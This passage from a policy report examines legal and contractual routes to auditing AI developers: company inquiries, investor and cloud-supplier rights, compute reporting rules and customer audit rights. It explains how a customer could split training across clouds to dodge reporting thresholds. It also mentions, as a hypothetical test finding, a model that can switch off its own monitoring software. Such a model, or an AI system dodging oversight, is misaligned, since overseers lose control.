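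The Chamber can order interim measures at any stage, even before the investigators finish. If it finds mismanagement, it can annul decisions, dismiss directors, appoint temporary ones or dissolve the company. Dutch law has no derivative suit, Chambers notes, so the inquiry is one of the main ways for shareholders to challenge a board.

In November 2008 the Chamber ordered an inquiry into Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer that had collapsed that year. The investigators reported about 19 months later, in June 2010. In April 2012 the Chamber found mismanagement, including in what Fortis had told investors about its exposure to American subprime mortgages, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding in 2013. The investigation was much shorter than in the Volkswagen case, but still too long for anyone hoping to stop the release of a model.

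Other countries set higher percentages. In Britain, holders of 10% of a company's shares, or any 200 members, can ask a minister to appoint inspectors, and in Japan holders of 3% can ask a court to appoint an inspector.

### From company conduct to AI models

An AI audit could copy several features of these procedures, including the court-appointed examiner, who does not depend on the developer for the job, unlike an auditor the developer chooses. The German rule on secrets would also suit AI, because a developer could keep the details of its security out of the report but could not suppress a finding that its directors had lied about them.

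Finding qualified examiners would be difficult but possible. Section 143 allows examiners with skills other than accounting, so a German court could appoint a machine-learning researcher. However, few researchers are qualified, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. A developer might use those connections to challenge an examiner's independence in court, much as Volkswagen sued over the independence of its auditor.

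The examiner's powers may not provide the access to models and staff that Brundage and colleagues want. Section 145 covers the company's assets, which arguably include a model's weights, but legislators had cash and goods in mind. A judge would have to decide whether the power to examine an asset includes running experiments on it, perhaps with expensive compute that the developer pays for. Board members must give explanations, but engineers are likely to know the most about a model.

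Both procedures also focus on what a company has already done. In the Volkswagen affair, emissions tests in the United States revealed the irregularities in 2014, and the special auditor would have investigated who was responsible and how much the irregularities had cost. A special audit of an AI developer could similarly establish whether directors ignored a warning, but it would be poorly suited to discovering an unknown danger in a model, because petitioners need grounds for suspicion before an audit can begin.

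Delay may be the most serious obstacle. Developers release new models every few months, so even an examiner as quick as those at Fortis would probably report on a model that the developer had since replaced. The Dutch interim measures are the best remedy for this in either system. If petitioners persuaded the Enterprise Chamber that a release was dangerous, the court might suspend the board's decision or appoint a temporary director while the investigators worked, but it would have to judge the danger without their report.

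## Investors and compute suppliers: rights written into contracts

Investors in a private company seldom rely on inspection statutes, because they can make the company promise them information before they invest. The cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing power bargain in the same way. Some have used their contracts to get information about Anthropic and OpenAI that no court would order disclosed to a small shareholder. But these contracts benefit only the parties that sign them, and the companies rich enough to get good terms from a leading developer are often its competitors.

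### The major investor

American start-ups often draft their investment contracts from free templates published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body whose *Model Legal Documents* page calls them "industry-embraced". The NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) gives most of its information rights to "Major Investors", defined as those who hold at least a certain number of shares, alone or together with their affiliates. The template leaves the number blank for the parties to negotiate. Funds under the same management company count as affiliates, so a venture-capital firm can combine the stakes of all its funds to reach the threshold, but unrelated investors cannot combine theirs.

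When a threshold is a fixed number of shares, the percentage it represents falls as the company issues more shares, and its dollar value changes with the share price. Suppose a company has 50 million shares and sets the threshold at one million, or 2%. If it later issues another 50 million, the threshold falls to 1%, and early investors who keep their million shares remain Major Investors. New investors have to pay the current price for a million shares, which is $2 million at $2 each and $200 million at $200 each. Early investors can still lose their status if holders of enough of the company's securities agree to amend the contract and raise the number.

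Under the template, a Major Investor receives:

- annual accounts, which the parties may agree to have audited
- unaudited quarterly accounts, within 45 days of the end of the quarter
- a quarterly statement of how many shares and options exist
- monthly accounts within 30 days, if the investor negotiates for them
- the annual budget and business plan, once the board has approved them

A Major Investor can also visit the company's premises, examine its books and records, and question its officers, at the investor's expense. The investor may do this only to monitor the investment or make decisions about it. The company does not have to create new information, and it can withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. At an AI developer, that exception could cover almost everything about a model. For example, if testers found that a model could switch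 off its own monitoring software, the company could disclose the cost of the testing but withhold the results.

Some investors negotiate for additional rights. An optional clause in the template lets a named investor send a non-voting observer to board meetings and receive the same papers as the directors. An observer could therefore see a safety warning that the board received and ignored. The company can still send the observer out of the room to protect trade secrets or avoid competitive harm. The NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) is a template for giving one investor rights beyond those that all investors have. Two investors with equal stakes can therefore have very different access, depending on how much the company wanted their money.

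### Small investors, rivals and public bodies

The template takes information rights away from small investors. Everyone who signs it waives the right to inspect records under Section 220 until the company lists. Major Investors have contractual rights instead, but other investors can request only the statement of shares and options, at most once a quarter. An investor one share below the threshold would have no right to see the accounts or the board's minutes. The NVCA notes that a waiver is not effective if it appears only in the company's charter or bylaws, so the template puts it in a contract that investors sign.

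The template also has an optional clause that lets the company refuse an inspection by any Major Investor that the board reasonably determines is a competitor. A financial firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of every rival and cannot choose any rival's directors. A fund with 19% of OpenAI and no say over its board could therefore inspect Anthropic's books under a contract like this one. The parties can also name a company that will never count as a competitor. The NVCA advises caution with strategic investors, meaning companies that invest partly for business reasons, because they may be competitors. A developer that urgently needs computing power might not be able to insist on excluding them.

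Public bodies can also lose access because they may have to share what they learn. Public-records laws apply to many state pension funds and universities. Under another optional clause, such a body would not get a Major Investor's information rights if it took up new shares through a venture-capital fund. This protects the company, since a journalist could otherwise request its accounts from the pension fund, but it also excludes some of the investors who answer most directly to the public.

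Investors who get information must keep it confidential and use it only to monitor their investment. They can pass it to their lawyers and accountants or disclose it when the law requires, but they cannot publish it. A venture-capital firm that discovered a safety failure could press the developer in private or sell its shares to a buyer who agreed to the same secrecy, but it could not warn the people the model might harm.

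All these rights end immediately before the company lists. The NVCA explains that a listed company can give investors only what it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Otherwise, a large holder with monthly accounts could trade ahead of everyone else. The law firm Nixon Peabody confirms that such rights typically end when a company lists, is sold or goes into liquidation. The waiver of Section 220 ends at the same time, so investors lose their monthly accounts but can again ask for board minutes if they have a proper purpose. If Anthropic's early investors had terms like these, their rights changed in this way when the company went public in November 2026.

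Suppliers' commercial contracts with a developer can continue after it goes public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, citing Amazon's accounts, that a credit facility between Amazon and Anthropic runs until thirty months after Anthropic goes public.

### What the FTC found in the cloud partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has examined what cloud companies get from AI developers. It did not need a stake in any of them, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business even when it has no specific law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for their agreements, the strategy behind them and how they worked in practice, including any oversight rights and the topics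 of regular meetings. The companies supplied information until September 2024.

FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). At the time, public reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. The staff anonymised or redacted confidential material and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a particular term, so it is hard to tell which developer agreed to which terms.

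| Type of right | What FTC staff found |
|---|---|
| Consultation | At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions |
| Influence over the board | Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years |
| Technical access | Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code |
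| Exchange of staff | At least one partnership let engineers work inside the other company |
| Business data | At least one cloud company could see the developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends |
| Model outputs | At least one cloud company had access to the developer's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them |

This is much more than a Major Investor receives under the NVCA template. One company described embedded engineers as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Some suppliers therefore had access to the training methods and employees that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see. But this access was an information right rather than an external audit. Its purpose was to improve products, and nothing in the staff's findings suggests that the suppliers had to check the developer against a safety standard or report what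 they found.

Suppliers could also influence when a model came out. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own until the model was available on its partner's cloud. A supplier with that right would learn about a release in advance, and might object if the developer wanted to delay it for more safety tests, because the supplier's customers would be waiting too.

The staff worried mainly about competition. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. An internal document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. Audit rights would give suppliers more opportunities to copy this research unless an independent auditor carried out the audits.

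The study did not find that anyone had broken the law, and the staff note that it was not a formal legal or economic analysis. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported parts of the study and dissented from others. The study's facts about the contracts are the most useful part for comparing information rights, because the companies had to supply the documents and had little reason to exaggerate how much their partners could see.

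### Influence without votes

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked, more narrowly, whether the same partnerships were mergers that it could investigate. British law counts a deal as a merger if it gives one company "material influence" over another, which can come from a commercial relationship as well as from shares.

The CMA closed all three cases. In September 2024 it decided it lacked jurisdiction over Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's British turnover was too low and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. That November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. The CMA took into account that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power. Its reasoning supports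 the idea that supplying compute can give a company power over a developer, but a finding of material influence does not entitle the supplier to information.

Under the terms announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

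The expert panel is a rare example of a supplier using a contract to get an outside check on a developer's claims. Microsoft had an obvious interest in it, because without a panel OpenAI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights just by making an announcement. But the panel was to verify a system's capability, not its safety, and only if OpenAI made the claim.

Anthropic's suppliers have bought more shares without getting any votes. Zinner reports that seven companies took part in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All seven received non-voting Class N shares.

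Google paid about $10 billion and AMD paid $2.5 billion, and both sums counted towards financing they had already promised. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, offers loans to help Anthropic pay the rent on that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

Non-voting shares keep suppliers from electing directors but do not limit what suppliers learn or what they can demand under other contracts. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if the rent goes unpaid. He adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's credit facility similarly becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

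### Who would qualify with 10% of the compute?

A legislature could try to use this dependence for the public's benefit by giving an audit right to anyone who supplies a large enough share of a developer's compute. No such right appears to exist. We can estimate who would qualify at a 10% threshold from Anthropic's disclosed contracts, but the answer depends on what the rule measures.

Stake is easiest to measure in money. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Forkast reports that the SpaceX contract ends in May 2029. From December 2026, that leaves 30 monthly payments of $1.25 billion, or $37.5 billion in total.

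| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Share of $900 billion | Owns shares in Anthropic? | Sells rival AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 13% | Yes, 13.4% | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 12% | Yes, 14.6% | Yes |
| SpaceX | $37.5 billion | 4% | None reported | Yes |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | 3% | Yes | Yes |

Only Google and Amazon would meet a 10% threshold on this measure. If the total is the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz took from Anthropic's October filing, their shares would be about 15% and 14%, and the other two would still fall below the threshold.

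SpaceX would qualify if the rule counted one year's payments instead. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. SpaceX charges $15 billion a year, or 21% of that. SpaceX's share is therefore 4% or 21%, depending on the period counted.

The list changes again if compute is measured by electrical power. Anthropic has announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom together. Forkast also reports an agreement for two gigawatts of AMD chips, starting in the first half of 2027. If these agreements do not overlap, AMD would account for 17% of the twelve gigawatts. AMD makes chips but does not run a large cloud service, so it might know little about how Anthropic uses them.

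The rule would also have to define who counts as a supplier. Forkast describes an arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, with Broadcom's credit supporting the debt. Epoch AI explains that institutional investors lend the money for such deals upfront, while Broadcom and Google make the future payments more dependable. Google, Broadcom, the leasing company and the owner of the data centre could each claim to supply the same chips. The leasing company might have the best legal claim, but it probably has no engineers who could understand an audit.

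A claimant would struggle to prove its share without help from the developer. Amazon knows how many chips it rents to Anthropic but not how many Anthropic rents from everyone else, and the share is

supplier's compute / developer's total compute.

Anthropic could refuse to disclose its total compute because the supplier had not yet established its right to information. A workable rule would therefore have to require the developer to report that total to a regulator or publish it.

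The share can also change quickly. A developer could move work to another supplier just before an audit, or divide its contracts so that every supplier had 9%. Having many suppliers is a sensible precaution against shortages, so it would be hard to show that a developer had divided its contracts to avoid an audit.

Developers that own their data centres would escape altogether. If the threshold is t and the developer supplies a fraction s of its own compute, the number of outside suppliers who can qualify is at most

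(1 − s) / t.

A 10% threshold could give audit and information rights to as many as ten suppliers of a developer that rents all its compute, but to none if the developer owns 95% of it. Google trains Gemini largely on its own infrastructure, and SpaceX has its own supercomputers for Grok, so a compute-share test would apply mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google would gain a right to audit Anthropic without being subject to such audits itself.

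There is still a reasonable case for involving suppliers. They have technical expertise, a developer can hardly ignore them, and a disaster that bankrupted the developer would leave their bills unpaid. Broadcom and Google have a particular reason to want Anthropic to stay solvent because they are supporting its debts.

For most other safety problems, investors and compute suppliers have an interest in avoiding audits. Google is both a supplier and a large shareholder of Anthropic, so it would lose money if an audit led Anthropic to stop training a profitable model. But Google is also a competitor, and might gain from the delay. Either motive could distort its decision about whether to ask for an audit, for reasons that have little to do with the public's safety. A supplier's request might still be useful if it led a regulator to appoint an independent auditor and the supplier saw only the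 published report, as with a German special audit.

### Making cloud companies report their customers

Another approach is to give compute suppliers a duty to report instead of a right to information. Know-your-customer rules make banks check who their clients are and report suspicious payments. Similar rules would make cloud companies identify their customers and tell the government when one of them trains a large AI model. Because the information would go to the government, a supplier could not use the rule to learn a rival's secrets.

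A cloud company can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data or code. It knows how many chips the customer is renting, how fast they are and how long they run, because it needs these facts for the bill. If n chips each perform up to f operations a second, and the customer uses a fraction u of that speed for T seconds, the total is

n × f × u × T.

The only uncertain quantity is u, the fraction of full speed at which the chips run, which the supplier can roughly estimate from their power consumption. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The supplier cannot tell from these figures what the model can do, and might not even be able to tell whether the customer is training one model, training several small ones or answering questions from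 millions of users.

The United States came close to adopting such a rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to require reports from cloud companies when foreign customers trained powerful models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The cloud companies would also have to report, generally within 15 days, when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

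The proposal would not have covered American developers' own training, so Anthropic could have trained any model on Amazon's chips without triggering a report. The rule was meant to stop foreign hackers and governments from using American computers, and it would have revealed little about what Anthropic or OpenAI was building.

The department left the exact trigger for later, and until it chose one, Biden's order used an interim test with two conditions, both of which had to be met. Training the model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, and the customer had to train it on a cluster in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. The 100,000 chips in the example just reach that capacity. A customer with half as many chips could have avoided a report by training the same model more slowly, over 58 days, because its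 cluster would have been below the capacity threshold.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the main basis for requiring reports on AI training. The identity checks also rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still adopt them separately. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Any future rule would have to deal with customers who split their work to avoid it. The simplest method is to open several accounts with the same cloud company, but the company can link them if they share a payment method, an address or an owner. It can also notice when chips in separate accounts exchange large amounts of data. A customer who uses shell companies and keeps each account's work separate is harder to catch.

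Splitting work among several cloud companies is more effective, because each one sees only its own part. Four companies could each supply 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations towards a model that needs 10²⁶. Running the four parts at once is difficult, since the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results and connections between distant data centres are slower. Running them one after another is easier. The customer trains the model for a while on one cloud, saves it, copies it to another and continues.

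A government could lower the trigger and add up the reports itself. At a trigger of 10²⁵ operations, each of the four companies would have to report, and officials could match the customer's name across the reports. The customer could then stay below the trigger by using eleven clouds instead of four, though this would be much more trouble, and the lower trigger would catch many more ordinary businesses. The reports would also have to cover customers who split their work for innocent reasons. Anthropic, for example, uses capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single supplier can see all of its computing, even though Anthropic is not hiding anything.

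## Customers: audit rights and account size

European law gives some customers the right to audit an AI developer, either because they are financial firms that depend on its service or because it handles personal data for them. Neither right requires a minimum spend, and spending a lot with a developer doesn't by itself give a customer the right to audit it. If a rule set a minimum of, for example, $10 million a year, about 250 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers would qualify.

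### What a bank's contract must contain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It is meant to keep financial firms running when their computer systems fail or come under attack. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Its strictest contract rules apply when a firm buys a digital service that supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law.

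For those services, Article 30 requires a contract that:

- gives the firm, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier
- lets them copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations
- makes the supplier cooperate fully with inspections
- sets measurable service levels and makes the supplier report anything that might prevent it from meeting them
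- makes the supplier maintain and test contingency plans
- gives the firm enough time to move to another supplier when the contract ends

A small payments company that spends $50,000 a year on Claude to decide which transfers to block would probably need all of these terms. A bank that spends $20 million on Claude to write advertisements probably would not, and DORA does not cover a supermarket chain, whatever it spends. The only concession to the customer's size is that financial firms with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover may agree to have an independent third party, appointed by the supplier, exercise the audit rights for them.

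The duty to secure these terms falls on the financial firm. If a developer refuses to sign, the firm cannot use DORA to force the developer to accept them and has to buy from someone else. The requirement still gives banks some bargaining power, because a developer that rejects the terms loses the banks' most important work.

A firm also makes the first judgment about which of its functions are critical. A bank keen to use a new model and a developer keen to avoid inspections would both find it convenient to call the model a drafting aid. Supervisors can challenge that label, and DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts that marks which ones support critical functions.

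A bank could use a DORA audit to check whether the service is secure, whether it will stay available and what happens to the bank's data. It could also reasonably ask how the developer tests a new version before it replaces the one that screens payments. It would struggle more to justify asking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since that danger has little to do with the bank's operations.

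### Sharing an audit or relying on a certificate

A supplier with a thousand banks as customers could face a thousand inspections, and few banks could afford to inspect every supplier properly. A supplementary EU regulation from 2024 therefore lets firms hold pooled audits, in which several customers of the same supplier hire one team and share its findings. European banks, insurers and exchanges have audited large cloud companies this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

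Shareholders combine their stakes under company law to qualify for rights that none of them has alone. Banks that pool an audit each have the audit right already, but pooling lets them share the cost. If an audit cost $500,000 (an invented figure), 20 banks would pay $25,000 each. They can also share skilled auditors, which helps because DORA requires the auditors of a technically complex service to have suitable skills, and few banks employ people who could examine an AI developer.

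Firms may also rely on certificates and on audit reports that the supplier provides, but the 2024 regulation doesn't let them rely on these alone over time. They must check that the report covers the systems they use and that a competent auditor tested whether the controls worked in practice. They must also have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope, and keep the right to carry out their own audit.

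DORA also lets the two sides agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. A developer that serves thousands of businesses from the same machines could invoke this provision often, so the "unrestricted" right may in practice become a negotiated visit and a set of reports.

### The supervisors' own powers

Some suppliers matter to so many financial firms that the EU supervises them directly. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate these suppliers as critical, based on how many important firms depend on the supplier, what those firms use it for and how easily they could replace it. One of the authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and recommend changes, even though it is not a customer.

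A designated supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion. At that revenue, the maximum penalty would be about $126,000 a day, or $23 million over six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for ignoring its recommendations, but national supervisors can make financial firms stop using the service as a last resort.

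The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This matters because many companies buy Claude from a cloud provider, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*).

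A bank that buys Claude through Amazon has its main contract with Amazon. Under a 2025 EU regulation on subcontracting, Amazon must ensure that subcontractors underpinning a critical service give the bank the same audit rights that Amazon does. Anthropic would probably count as such a subcontractor if it helped to run the service. If Amazon ran the model entirely on its own machines, Anthropic might argue that it had supplied a product and was not a subcontractor.

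### Reports, logs and the choice of plan

European data-protection law gives a much larger group of customers an audit right. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a business that has a supplier process personal data on its behalf must have a contract that allows audits, including inspections. A two-person accountancy firm has the same right as a multinational. But the audit concerns how the supplier handles personal data, and suppliers usually try to satisfy the customer with an independent auditor's report before allowing a visit.

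Anthropic has one set of terms for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and another for commercial customers. Commercial customers use its Team and Enterprise plans or its application programming interface (API), which connects other software to Claude. Anthropic also offers documents to help customers' security, legal and procurement teams assess the company. OpenAI and Google make a similar distinction between individual and commercial customers. The table compares some of the terms the three companies offered in 2025.

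| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent security reports | Business customers, on request | Business customers, on request | Cloud customers |
| Logs of what a company's own users did | Most complete on the Enterprise plan | Enterprise plan | Cloud customers, with some logs switched off by default |
| No storage of prompts and answers | Approved API customers | Approved commercial customers | Customers who choose certain settings and, in some cases, get approval |

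These rights mostly depended on the customer's plan or the company's approval, and a qualifying plan could be fairly cheap. Sacra reports that Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan now starts at $20 per seat per month with a minimum of 20 seats, which is $4,800 a year plus usage. Google set an even lower threshold for one protection. Outside Europe, it could use what people typed into the free version of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not what they typed into the paid version.

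A customer's choice of account can have unforeseen consequences. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users, including paying subscribers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with a no-storage agreement.

Customers can also respond to terms they dislike by spending less. Mowshowitz lists data-retention problems with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

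None of the rights in the table amounts to an external audit of the developer's safety work. The logs record what the customer's own staff do, and the security reports assess controls such as limits on who can get into the developer's systems. A large customer may negotiate further rights in a private contract, but standard terms do not appear to let anyone examine a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities.

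Even after a good audit, a customer couldn't be sure it was receiving the model the auditor examined. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Sacra notes that Anthropic has no plans to deploy it.

### A $10 million test at Anthropic

Customer figures from Anthropic's prospectus show what a spending threshold would do. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports how many customers brought in at least $100,000, $1 million and $10 million in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. These groups overlap, so the first three rows of the table come from subtracting the higher-spending customers from each group. The last row comes from Sacra.

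| Annual revenue from the customer | Number of customers | Passes a $10 million test? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | About 250 | Yes |
| $1 million to $10 million | About 1,650 | No |
| $100,000 to $1 million | About 10,000 | No |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million | No |

About six customers in every million would pass the test. The 40 million smaller customers provide 26% of revenue, or roughly $9.2 billion a year, which is more than 900 times the threshold. But they pay an average of only about $230 each, so they could hardly organise to use an audit right even if the rule allowed aggregation.

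For the largest customers, $10 million is a small sum. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers, whom Anthropic does not name, supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each, and a customer spending at that rate would pass the test in less than two days.

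A fixed spending threshold also becomes easier to meet as customers use more AI. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Customers that Anthropic already had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. At that rate, a customer that spent $1.2 million one year would pass a $10 million threshold the next.

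A test based on a customer's share of the developer's revenue could become harder to pass. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but that no customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. A 10% test would have admitted two customers in 2025 and none in those nine months, even though Anthropic's revenue had grown sharply.

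The rule would also have to define "customer". The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that Anthropic counts organisations with more than $100,000 of revenue and does not track "enterprise" customers. Anthropic also seems to count the buyers who purchase through cloud companies as its customers, rather than the cloud companies themselves. It reports no customer above 10% of revenue, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft together handled about 48%, so at least one of them must have handled 16% or more.

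If the law instead counted whoever pays Anthropic's invoice, the three cloud companies would qualify because of their customers' spending, and a bank that paid Amazon $15 million for Claude might not qualify. If the law counted what the bank paid Amazon, the bank could easily prove its spending, but a company that bought Claude both directly and through two clouds would have to add up three sets of invoices.

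### Pooled, split and resold accounts

Buying enough AI services to qualify for an audit is a poor strategy for an outsider. Someone who buys $10 million of stock to meet a shareholding test can sell it afterwards, but can't get a refund for answers Claude has already given. Anthropic also forbids users to resell its services, under what appear to be its consumer terms, so the outsider couldn't recover some of the money that way. A spending test is therefore much more likely to help companies that already depend on the developer than to help a campaigner who wants to scrutinize it.

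Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) puts this at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion and cites examples of violations such as unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries, including Russia. Anthropic told investors that it takes time to identify and block these customers, and it keeps receiving payments in the meantime.

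Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) adds that the rule-breakers probably include other AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. A lab doing this on a large scale could easily spend $10 million. A spending threshold with no test of who the customer is could give the developer's confidential records to a rival already copying its model.

Splitting an account usually makes a spending threshold harder to reach, but customers have other reasons to do it, such as hiding who they are. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that some groups had kept their access through subsidiaries in other countries. An audit rule could use the same ownership test to decide which accounts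 to add together. This would stop a developer from treating a customer's 12 subsidiaries as 12 small customers, but it would also favour conglomerates over independent businesses with the same needs.

Independent businesses could combine their spending if the rule allowed it. Forty companies that each spend $250,000 would reach $10 million, and a trade association could organise them more easily than millions of individuals. The companies would have to tell one another, or at least the association, how much they spend on AI. Competitors may not want to do this, and competition lawyers may advise against it.

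Some software companies are authorised to build products on Claude and charge their own clients for them. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to 200 hospitals could spend $10 million on Claude and qualify for an audit. None of the hospitals would qualify, though their patients would suffer if the model gave bad advice. The software company would have some reason to investigate, since the hospitals might sue it, but it would also have a reason not to publicise a flaw in its own product.

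### The fear of losing service

A customer with a right to audit may not want to use it if it depends on the supplier. In a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, cited by ITPro, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut off service the next day. About 27% said they relied on AI suppliers for nearly all their operations. Zapier sells software that connects businesses to many AI models, so it benefits if they worry about depending on one, but the figures are plausible for companies that already use AI heavily.

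Customers can lose a service quickly. In the summer of 2026, after it was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that this was the only way to comply in time. He said teams that had planned for such a loss barely noticed, while others had to scramble.

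A developer could discourage audits without making threats, by giving a customer that seeks one worse prices or later access to new models. The customer might never know why. DORA's notice periods and the time it allows for changing supplier offer some protection against a sudden cut-off, but worse treatment is harder to prove.

Anthropic also depends on its customers. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of them can cut their spending or cancel at any time. Sacra reports that at the end of September the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had yet to earn, less than it took in during the third quarter. Five customers with a quarter of its revenue could therefore get Anthropic to listen to their concerns without any audit right. Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers.

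This leverage is most useful to customers that can easily switch models, but they least need an audit because they can leave. The customers with the most to gain from an audit have built their operations around one model and would find it hard to risk their relationship with its developer. For them, an audit ordered by a supervisor or shared by 20 banks is safer than a request in one company's name. Charles Radclyffe, who runs another software company, suggested to ITPro that buyers ask their suppliers what those suppliers depend on and how much notice they give before major model changes. Buyers can get those answers before they commit to a supplier.

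### Researchers with an ordinary account

Independent researchers usually study commercial models as customers, through the same API as everyone else. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined researcher access at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that thorough testing was expensive and that some developers offered subsidised credits. But the developers chose who received the credits, and could favour research that matched their priorities or posed little commercial threat.

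The credits have been small. In 2025 OpenAI's programme offered researchers up to $1,000, and Anthropic offered free credits for work on AI safety. At current prices for Fable 5.1, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens (pieces of words) of text sent to the model, or 20 million tokens of text written by it. Anthropic's search for a new enzyme system used 210 million tokens in 21 hours.

Paying customers get only a limited view. Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers often could not use models without their filters, and that developers did not share training data or usage information. Many developers also changed their models without clear version numbers, which made results hard to reproduce. Access to the least restricted models still depends on whether the developer trusts the user. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and only approved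 users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use it. A researcher with an ordinary account may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

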